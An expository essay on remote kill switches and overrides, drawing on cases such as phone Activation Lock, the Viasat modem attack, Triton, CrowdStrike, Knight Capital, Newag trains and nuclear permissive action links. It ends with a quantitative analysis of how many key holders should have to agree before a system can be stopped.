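Suspicion of a kill switch can do damage even if none exists. Pemen expects reports of kill switches to reduce confidence in the affected products and perhaps raise insurance premiums. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that, within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. That fits Reber's warning about trust, although Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers.

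### A switch for captured tanks

In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It then used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish defenders. The internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain responded with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American.

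Zittrain proposed giving tanks and missiles an expiry date, beyond which they would keep working only if they received a coded renewal, perhaps by satellite. The renewals would be routine unless somebody stole the weapon. Introducing the essay on Slashdot, he suggested renewing a tank about every six months.

With renewals, an enemy who stole the key could keep captured tanks running, but he couldn't use it to halt an army's tanks mid-battle. To halt them, he would have to block the renewals and wait for the current ones to expire. But the rightful owner would also have to wait for captured tanks to stop working. A tank on a six-month renewal would have about three months left on average when it was captured, and ISIS attacked the dam within the same summer.

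Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. It could stay with the army that received the weapons or with the country that supplied them, though he expected many buyers to go elsewhere if the supplier kept it. The United Nations Security Council could also hold it and vote on whether to use it, though he thought a veto would usually prevent that. He recognised that a switch might fail when needed, or that an enemy might trigger it. He also worried that governments would ship more weapons because they trusted the switch, which would leave everyone worse off if people who captured the weapons learned to bypass it.

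Schneier and Zittrain disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Schneier thought remote control was comparatively easy in closed, specialised systems, such as military hardware. Zittrain says he is sceptical of kill switches, especially in consumer devices. An army has a single chain of command and owns all its tanks, so it largely avoids the problem of competing authorities. Schneier's other question, what happens when a device falls into the wrong hands, is harder to answer for weapons. ISIS could take a captured tank to a workshop and try to remove the switch. The proposal therefore depends on tamper resistance, meaning protection against someone who physically holds the device.

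### Did kill switches reduce phone theft?

To support his case, Zittrain noted that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple introduced a kill switch. Apple added this feature, called Activation Lock, in September 2013. It lets an owner disable a stolen phone remotely and is meant to stop anyone else from setting it up again. Samsung added a kill switch in April 2014, and California then required one in new smartphones.

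The best early evidence comes from New York City, where iPhone thefts fell by 17 per cent in the first five months of 2014 while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 51 per cent, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. A general fall in crime should have reduced both, so the difference suggests that thieves were avoiding the lock and that some stole other phones instead. If so, the lock prevented fewer thefts than the iPhone figure suggests. The numbers came from a coalition of officials campaigning for kill switches, and a change in how many people owned each brand could explain part of the gap.

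Later figures are harder to interpret because most new phones had locks by then, which left fewer phones without locks for comparison. San Francisco recorded 22 per cent fewer smartphone robberies in 2016 than in 2015, but larceny of all kinds also fell, by 8 per cent. In England and Wales the share of owners who had a phone stolen dropped from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 crime surveys, the largest fall in recent years. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), written with the Home Office, says better phone security probably played a significant part, but that this is impossible to establish for certain.

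The gains did not last in London. Police counted 64,000 stolen phones in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Thieves could sell one on the street for £300 to £400. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, Graham Farrell (2015) had expected gangs to get around kill switches in ways similar to those they used against an earlier measure. Mobile networks had been able to block stolen handsets by serial number for about 20 years, but few countries took part, so gangs shipped phones abroad or reprogrammed the numbers.

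The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* gives figures for 4,177 stolen iPhones. Activation Lock was on in 70 per cent, and 84 per cent later connected to Apple's network, mostly from overseas, so at least 54 per cent had the lock on and still connected. A connection doesn't prove that somebody defeated the lock, since a locked phone also contacts Apple when a buyer tries to set it up. But police told the committee they believed most exported phones went back into use.

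The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* reported in June 2026 that Apple had since tightened the system worldwide, and that there was an agreement to share the identifiers of stolen phones. Phone thefts and robberies in London had fallen by 18 per cent in a year. Police had also made hundreds of arrests and concentrated officers in the West End, so it is unclear from the figure how much the lock contributed.

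Together, these studies suggest that an owner-held switch deters theft for as long as thieves can't sell locked phones. None of them counted wrongful stops, so they provide almost no evidence about that risk.

### An update channel can already stop a device

A phone's maker can disable it too. Zittrain (2008), in *The iPhone kill switch*, pointed out that this power was just part of Apple's ability to reprogram any aspect of the phone remotely. A company that can replace a device's software can send a version that disables it. So a maker may be able to shut down a product even if it has no kill switch, which Reber's post doesn't mention when it praises timely patching.

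Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, examined the problem in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. But Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

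Some news reports called the capability Ruter had found a kill switch, but according to Carscoops, Ruter found no evidence of malicious activity. Yutong disputes the capability itself, saying in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. The approval rule is not evidence of what the connection would allow if somebody at Yutong, or an intruder, ignored it. Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the provider has since fixed them.

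The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so nobody could stop or repair it that way, and a mechanic has to connect to each bus to fix a security flaw. Ruter chose to keep the update channel and guard it. The Yutong bus had only one link between the outside world and its critical functions, which made the bus easy to isolate. Ruter is building firewalls and a way to delay incoming updates so that its staff can inspect them first. The delay would give staff a chance to catch a stop order sent to every bus at once, but it would also hold up urgent repairs, and inspectors could miss a timer hidden in an otherwise normal-looking update.

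### Who holds the switch, and can its effect be undone?

A phone lock controlled by the owner differs most from a manufacturer's access to a fleet of buses in who decides when to shut the device down. The phone's owner has a strong reason to avoid a wrongful shutdown because it would harm him, and a thief who steals his password can lock only his phone. When a manufacturer or government controls the switch, its mistakes harm other people, and one stolen key may work on every device.

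An owner who knows about a switch can prepare for it, as Ruter could by planning firewalls once it had found the SIM card. Proving that a device has no hidden switch is much harder. Experts at Eindhoven told Cursor that chips are too complex for anyone to be completely certain, even after removing a known connection. Nvidia faced the same difficulty in Beijing, since a company would deny having a hidden switch whether or not it had one.

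The design also determines how much damage a wrongful stop can do. A switch that only prevents a parked bus from starting is much safer than one that cuts power to a moving bus on a motorway.

The expected harm from a kill switch also depends on whether someone can reverse the stop. Farrell notes that the American bills on phone kill switches required that a recovered phone could be made to work again. This lowers *b*, the harm from a wrongful stop, because an owner locked out by mistake loses the use of the phone for a day rather than permanently. But a lock that the rightful owner can undo also gives thieves something to attack, and Farrell expected them to look for a way to reprogram it.

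## What has happened when overrides were captured, misfired or were missing?

When an override goes wrong, the damage can spread in minutes and take weeks to repair. In February 2022 intruders disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in one night, and five weeks later the operator was still supplying replacements. Such failures can also happen without an attacker. A faulty security update crashed more than 8 million computers in 2024, and in 2012 a trading firm lost $460 million in the 45 minutes before anyone stopped its software. The damage is harder to measure in two other cases. Malware reached the emergency shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and Polish trains would not start after an independent workshop serviced them, though their manufacturer denies locking them.

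### Viasat's satellite modems

Viasat, an American company, provides broadband in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. The network's operators can manage customers' modems remotely by sending them commands. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders used those commands to knock the modems offline.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the intruders entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance and moved through the network to the part that controls the modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and without that data a modem could not join the network. Staff were already dealing with modems in Ukraine that had started flooding the network with traffic shortly after 03:00 UTC. At about 04:15, large numbers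 of modems across much of Europe began dropping off the network, and this continued for about 45 minutes.

The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Aerospace America, citing a Johns Hopkins paper, adds that a fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon operates in Germany became "inaccessible" for command and control. The turbines kept generating power, but because the intruders had disabled the modems, operators could no longer monitor the turbines or shut them down remotely.

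Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many customers waited longer for service. Viasat repaired some modems over the air, but others could no longer join the network that carried the repair. A factory reset would have restored them, but Viasat decided that sending new ones was quicker, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors. Viasat says that it and Skylogic, the company running the affected part of the network, have since added protections, but it has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge them. An existing precaution confined the attack to one section of the network, so Viasat's government and mobile customers on the same satellite kept their service.

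The company wrote this account during the investigation, and Aerospace America notes that other accounts differ. In some of them, the intruders sent out a memory-wiping program from a server that delivers software to the modems. Viasat says it has no evidence that anyone misused the normal update process. The difference matters to designers because checking signatures on software updates would not have prevented the attack if ordinary management commands were enough to carry it out.

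### The safety controllers at a Saudi plant

A petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system is a set of controllers that can automatically halt the process when conditions become dangerous. In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against these controllers at a Saudi plant, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022).

The French company Schneider Electric made the controllers, sold as Triconex. Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that Schneider analysed the malware and found that it could use a previously unknown bug to change the controllers' memory and run unauthorised programs on them. An attacker with this control can shut down a healthy plant or keep the controllers from acting when pressure or temperature really is out of bounds.

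At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems wrongly took part of the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast offline, according to E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019). Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The attackers probably did not intend the shutdown, since it led to the discovery of the malware.

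Accounts differ on why the systems tripped. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* credits another safety system, which detected that the code in the Triconex controllers had changed. E&E News attributes the trip to the compromised Schneider equipment. That is plausible, because a Triconex controller runs three processors in parallel and compares their results, so clumsy tampering could make the results differ and send the controller to its safe state. On either account, a fail-safe design caused a visible stop, which was much less dangerous than a hidden attack on the kill switch.

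Part of the plant lost production, but the cost and length of the outage are less well established than in the other cases. Before restarting the equipment, someone had to find out why it had stopped and whether the controllers would work in a real emergency. Giles (2019) reports in MIT Technology Review that the plant called in Julian Gutmanis, a security consultant who had handled many cyberattacks, and that he was horrified to find the attackers could take over the last line of defence against a disaster.

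Schneider's controllers each have a physical key switch with a PROGRAM position for loading new code. Schneider afterwards reminded customers never to leave the switch in that position during normal operation. When customers follow this advice, somebody has to go to the controller and turn a key before loading new code, which makes a remote attacker's job much harder but also slows down the engineers.

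### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attacks. To keep up with attackers, the company sends its customers frequent small files that tell the software what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files as a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

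The file supplied 21 fields of data to software built to take 20, and the mismatch made Falcon try to read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, as The Independent explains. When something fails there, Windows shuts down the whole machine to protect its data, whereas this kind of error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release had a flaw that let this one through.

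TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were affected. Passengers were stranded at many airports. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this only protected computers that had not yet received it. A computer that already had it would crash, restart, load Falcon, read the file and crash again, often before it could connect to the internet and download the correction.

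A technician therefore usually had to go to each machine, start it in a recovery mode that did not load Falcon, and delete the file. Many companies had encrypted their disks to protect data on stolen laptops, so their technicians first had to look up a separate recovery key for each machine. Some of those keys were stored on servers that had also crashed.

By 24 July more than 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online, and by 29 July about 99 per cent, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so 99 per cent is close to a full recovery. Both figures include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still out of action after five days must have been higher than 3 per cent.

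CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the company added checks on the number of fields, began releasing these files in stages, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. A staged release would have exposed the fault on a small group of computers first. Like Ruter's plan to delay bus updates, staged releases also delay protection, in this case for the customers who receive the files last.

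A signature check would not have helped, because the file really did come from CrowdStrike.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and Knight had no procedure for stopping it. This account comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

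A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and any orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The rule is meant to keep one firm's mistake from ruining the firm or disrupting everyone else's trading.

The trouble began in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

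In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and no one checked his work. When the scheme opened on 1 August, orders with the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. With no counter to stop it, the server kept sending orders for shares Knight had already traded.

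Knight had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares then built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw the account growing, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

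So the technicians tried to find the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

By the time the orders stopped, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute the software ran. Its trades also helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, so other investors gained or lost money too.

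Stopping the software did not undo the trades, and Knight still had to get rid of the shares. It had trouble meeting the minimum capital requirement for brokers, and less than a year later its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including the lack of an automatic link between its financial limits and its orders.

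Stopping SMARS by mistake would have cost Knight far less than letting it run. The system handled roughly 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, so a halt of a few minutes would have annoyed customers and lost some business, but it could hardly have cost $10 million a minute. Knight had a similar, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could fail the same way.

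### The Polish trains

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland, owned 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2021 the railway invited bids for a major overhaul. Newag bid, but an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the work. SPS serviced the first trains and then could not get them to start.

RAILTARGET reports that when SPS coupled a working train to one of the dead ones to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention such a system. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a team of Polish security researchers, to examine the software.

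The researchers reported finding code that immobilised the trains under particular conditions. According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), a counter locked a train after it had stood idle for too many days. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* describes code that used satellite positioning to stop a train from starting if it had been at a competitor's workshop for 10 days. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* adds that some trains stopped after a million kilometres, and several others after 21 November 2022. If the researchers are right, this was a kill switch that the owner didn't know about, meant to bring repair work back to Newag.

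At one point, more than half of the railway's Impuls trains were out of service. The railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, and SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day. The contract allowed 60 working days for each train. In April 2022, seven months after signing it, the railway asked Newag for help starting one. INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* says the researchers got the trains running after two months of analysis.

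Newag denies all of it, saying in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) that it never built in anything to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It says that maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of its business, whereas unreliable trains would damage its sales. In its view, SPS took on the overhaul without a licence for the control software, lacked the skills to start the trains, and then paid hackers to break in. Newag also argues that tampering with the software could endanger passengers.

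Some of this is reasonable. An overhaul is due at about a million kilometres, so a stop at that distance could be a crude way of enforcing it. A workshop that restarts a train by bypassing its software might also disable something important. But a list of rival workshops' coordinates is hard to explain as a safety measure, and Newag's paper says only that the competition authority received a report about them. Newag also accepts that the work on the control system got the trains running, which suggests that the obstacle was in the software rather than the mechanical repairs.

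Newag's safety argument has weakened. The company at first demanded that the repaired trains leave service because hackers had altered them, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. It now concedes that Dragon Sector did not modify the software, according to Woźniak's report on the later court case, *Newag admits*.

In that case, which began in Warsaw in August 2024, Newag is suing SPS and the researchers for more than 6.4 million złoty, about €1.5 million, for breach of copyright and unfair competition. In a second case, in Gdańsk, it wants more than 5.1 million złoty, mainly for damage to its reputation. Spider's Web reported in March 2026 that neither court had reached a decision. Newag says that the competition authority looked at a complaint from SPS in 2022 and found nothing wrong, but the authority opened an inquiry after the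 researchers went public. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has also been examining a contract for 17 other Newag trains since March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

Little has changed in how the trains are protected. Newag recommended that railways check the integrity of their control software and seal the service connectors, but says nobody has acted on this. Seals would make tampering easier to spot, but they would also make it harder for an owner to find out whether the manufacturer had hidden a lock in the software.

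### Why repair took so much longer than the damage

In the Viasat and CrowdStrike cases, a single order or file went to a great many devices at once, but people had to repair or replace many of them one at a time. In the Viasat case, the order also disabled the connection through which a repair would normally arrive. An override that can cut off its own repair channel is especially dangerous, whoever holds it. According to the researchers, the trains had a similar problem because the only workshop that could readily unlock them belonged to the company that had locked them.

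Knight's losses were permanent for a different reason. The other party to a completed trade may not want to reverse it, whereas a stopped modem or computer can be started again. When a running system does irreversible damage and a stopped one can be restarted, it makes sense to stop early and investigate afterwards. This worked at Petro Rabigh even though the attackers were inside the controllers.

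The cases can't be ranked by harm. The harm is measured in dollars in one case and in modems or idle trains in others, and nobody knows what would have happened if the Saudi controllers had failed during a gas leak.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

A collection of well-known failures can't show how often overrides fail, because it leaves out the successes. Other failures are easy to find, such as the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American phone companies or blockchain pause functions that did not work when needed, but adding them would not help us estimate the rate.

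Suppose that a fraction *f* of all uses of overrides fail, that the public hears about a fraction *u* of the failures, and that it hears about a fraction *v* of the successes. Among the uses that the public knows about, the share of failures is

*f · u / (f · u + (1 − f) · v)*

If an override fails once in a thousand uses, and the news reports every failure but only one success in a thousand, then about half of the known uses are failures, and an observer who relied on the news would overestimate the failure rate about five-hundredfold. The real shares of failures and successes that get reported are unknown, and some failures probably go unreported too. For example, if the engineers at Petro Rabigh had blamed their shutdown on faulty equipment, nobody would have counted it as an attack.

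It is also unclear what total to compare the failures with. For updates that misfire, it could be the number of updates sent, and CrowdStrike had presumably sent a great many without trouble. For stolen overrides, the number of uses matters less than how many overrides exist and how long they have been exposed to attack. For missing overrides, the total is the number of emergencies in which somebody needed to stop the system, including those that ended harmlessly and left no record.

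Even in a detailed investigation, investigators may barely mention an override that works. In a footnote to its order, the SEC notes that one of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown, which halted certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but does not say how often it had been triggered or how much money it had saved.

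## How should the power to stop a system be divided?

Designers usually do best to divide the power to stop a system among several people and require only some of them to agree. If one person can stop the system alone, so can anyone who steals that person's key or deceives them. Requiring everyone to agree lets one person who is asleep, ill or unwilling keep it running. The best number to require depends on whether an unnecessary shutdown or a failure to shut down would do more harm, and on how likely a single cause is to affect several people at once.

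### Always and never

The US military wants a nuclear weapon to detonate on its target whenever the President orders it, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. A weapon that fails to detonate after a genuine order is like a missed stop, and one fired without authority is like a wrongful stop. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that many steps that helped with "always" made "never" harder to guarantee, and vice versa.

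The "never" requirement includes preventing accidents. Until a weapon has received its arming signals, its chance of detonating in ordinary conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. Designers therefore put two switches, called stronglinks, in the path of the current that fires the weapon. Each switch lets current through only after it receives its own complicated pattern of pulses. A person has to enter one pattern, and the other often comes from sensors that recognise the weapon's flight path. Because the patterns differ, a flaw in one switch should leave the other working.

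Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that lightning is very unlikely to produce such a pattern, but a thief might be able to imitate it. The designers needed a lock to keep thieves and rogue officers from using a weapon.

### Locks on the warheads

In the early 1960s the United States kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries with only token American guards. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, quotes a report on an inspection in Germany and Turkey. A foreign pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. A sentry in Germany, asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, said he would shoot the pilot, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead.

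President Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 nuclear weapons that the United States had dispersed to NATO commands. The main result was the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The lock sits deep inside the weapon, and if a thief tries to bypass it, other mechanisms can wreck the weapon without a nuclear explosion. The military was slow to install PALs, and twenty years after development began, about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks.

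The codes were hard to manage. If all the weapons had shared one code, a technician who unlocked a single bomb to change its battery might have learned how to arm them all, but giving each weapon its own code would have left headquarters with thousands to send during a war. The designers gave small batches of weapons their own codes and looked for a way to derive these from a master code. Modern American systems use one-way cryptography to derive each weapon's code from a master code, so a technician can't work backwards from a weapon to the master code.

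Some American weapons also have a kill switch, which the Department of Defense calls the command disablement system. It lets people on the spot make a warhead inoperable without an explosion. A separate system on some weapons automatically destroys critical parts when it detects a break-in. A false alarm would ruin a working weapon, but that is much less serious than letting a thief keep one.

### The eight zeros

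Under the two-person rule, at least two trained people must be present during any work on an American nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action by the other. Two officers also have to turn keys to launch a land-based missile. The President, however, can order a launch alone, so the power is divided only among people lower in the chain of command.

Two launch officers could still conspire to launch a missile, unless they needed a code from outside. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Minuteman missiles had long lacked this protection because their secret unlock code was eight zeros. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

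Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches in the launch centre. Its checklist told the crew to turn a switch that unlocked the missiles, with no step for entering a different code. The 1978 checklist has that step. Between the two editions, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had replaced the panels. It wanted to save money on crews and let one officer sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the two-person rule. According to its official history for 1977, it therefore removed the enabling code from the launch centres, so crews would have to receive it with their orders.

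That history is strong evidence for Blair's main point. Until 1977 the crews had the code, so it could not stop them, whatever its digits were. The Air Force's statement might be literally true if it meant that no crew had ever used the zeros in a real attack, but that would not answer Blair's point.

Bellovin objects instead that Blair confused PALs, which are inside the warhead, with the separate controls on the missile that carries it. He says the government wanted PALs mainly to keep allies or advancing Soviet troops from using captured weapons, not to restrain American launch officers. The zeros didn't surprise him, because the Pentagon worried a great deal that a faulty lock would block a legitimate launch. *Nuclear Command and Control* disputes this motive, saying that the government presented the locks to Congress as protection against foreigners, while the President's science adviser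 worried most about an American officer acting on his own.

The codes now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

### Delegation

If the code is kept far from the missiles, an enemy may be able to prevent a launch by killing the people who hold it or cutting their communications. President Eisenhower dealt with this danger in 1957 by authorising commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had such authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of it in 1976, and the public doesn't know whether any remains.

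Delegation costs almost nothing and works when communications fail. The President can make the conditions as narrow as he likes and can, at least in principle, take the authority back once he is in touch again. But a lock that needed a code from Washington would stop the commander from acting when he was cut off, so he must already have everything required to give a valid order. Officers below him could not tell whether he was acting within his instructions. Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear anti-aircraft missiles, which are useful only for a short time and would explode mostly over American and Canadian territory.

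Britain combined delegation with shared control. Its missile submarines carry the arming material in safes that the officers control, along with a letter from the Prime Minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire without word from London, even if the Prime Minister is dead.

### How sensors vote

Industrial engineers face the same choice when they decide how many sensors must agree before a plant shuts down. The shutdown controllers that Triton attacked in Saudi Arabia act on readings from such sensors. A pressure sensor can stick at a normal reading and miss a dangerous rise, or give a false high reading and cause an unnecessary shutdown, which engineers call a spurious trip.

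Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the four common arrangements. In one-out-of-one (1oo1) voting, a single sensor controls the shutdown. With two sensors, either can stop the plant (1oo2), or both have to signal a shutdown (2oo2). With three, any two can stop it (2oo3).

The refining magazine PTQ (2024) compares them using simplified formulas, which it says are for explanation, not real calculations. Let *λ* be the number of times per year a sensor fails in a way that would make it miss an emergency, *s* the number of times per year it raises a false alarm, and *T* the number of years between tests. PTQ's figures correspond to *λ* = 0.02, *s* = 0.01 and *T* = 1. The last two formulas for spurious trips are rounded slightly here.

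| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *λT*/2 = 0.01 | *s* = 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | (*λT*)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2*s* = 0.02 |
| 2oo2 | *λT* = 0.02 | *s*²*T* = 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | (*λT*)² = 0.0004 | 3*s*²*T* = 0.0003 |

A sensor that sticks at a random moment stays stuck for half the test interval on average, so the average chance that one sensor is stuck is *λT*/2. The chance that two sensors are both stuck at time *t* after a test is about (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3 over the interval. Three sensors make three possible pairs, and 2oo3 voting fails if any pair is stuck, so its average chance of failure is three times as large.

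Adding a second sensor can therefore make matters worse if the voting is poorly chosen. With 1oo2 voting, the second sensor makes the plant 75 times less likely to miss an emergency but doubles the spurious trips. With 2oo2 voting, it almost eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of a missed emergency. Three sensors with 2oo3 voting improve on a single sensor in both respects, though PTQ notes that 2oo3 still misses more emergencies than 1oo2 and trips needlessly more often than 2oo2.

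With 2oo3 voting, the plant also stays protected after one unit fails. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that if the failed unit is stuck voting to stop, the other two become a 1oo2 system, since only one more vote is needed to stop the plant. If the failed unit is stuck voting to keep running, both of the others have to vote to stop, as in 2oo2.

These formulas assume that sensors fail independently, but one blocked pipe or one badly trained technician may disable several. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61508, allows for this with *β*, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the shared-cause term the same form for 1oo2 and 2oo3. If *β* is 5 per cent for both and repairs take no time, shared causes add 0.0005 to the chance of missing an emergency in either arrangement.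 The totals become about 0.0006 for 1oo2 and 0.0009 for 2oo3, mostly from shared causes.

Using the same *β* for both arrangements ignores the difference between a cause that disables two of three sensors and one that disables all three. If only two fail, the third can still stop the plant in an arrangement where any single sensor is enough. Under 2oo3 voting, the plant would keep running through the emergency because two sensors must agree to stop it. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a method that corrects for this with a separate factor for each voting arrangement, and notes that a draft of IEC 61508 suggested similar factors. The 2010 edition of the standard includes such a correction, which raises *β* by 50% for 2oo3.

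### Choosing how many key holders must agree

A group of key holders can use the same kind of rule. In k-of-n authorisation, an override works only if at least *k* of *n* key holders agree. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, note that a k-of-n system fails once *n* − *k* + 1 of its parts have failed. If three of five holders must sign a stop order, a stop becomes impossible when any three of them can't be reached. An attacker would need three holders' keys to issue a stop order.

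Suppose that each of five holders has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of his key to an attacker in a given year, and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable when an emergency comes. If these events are independent, the chance of a wrongful stop in a year is

*W(k) = Σ C(5, i) · 0.01^i · 0.99^(5−i)*, summed from *i* = *k* to 5,

where *C(5, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from five. The chance *M(k)* of a missed stop in an emergency has the same form, with 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.01 and 0.99 and the sum running from *i* = 6 − *k* to 5.

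| Holders who must agree (*k*) | Wrongful stop, per year | Missed stop, per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 23% |

To choose a row, the designer has to compare the costs. Suppose that an emergency comes once in ten years on average, that a missed stop costs *a*, and that a wrongful stop costs *b*. The expected harm per year is

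*0.1 · a · M(k) + b · W(k)*

Requiring two signatures gives the lowest total harm when a missed stop does between about 9 and 16,000 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Above that range, one signature is best. Below it, three are best until a wrongful stop does about 220 times as much harm as a missed one, and beyond that point four are best. These ranges are wide, so a designer needs only a rough estimate of the harms. At Knight Capital, a needless halt would have done little harm, so one or two signatures should have been enough to order one. Three or four would make more sense for a switch that could black out a city.

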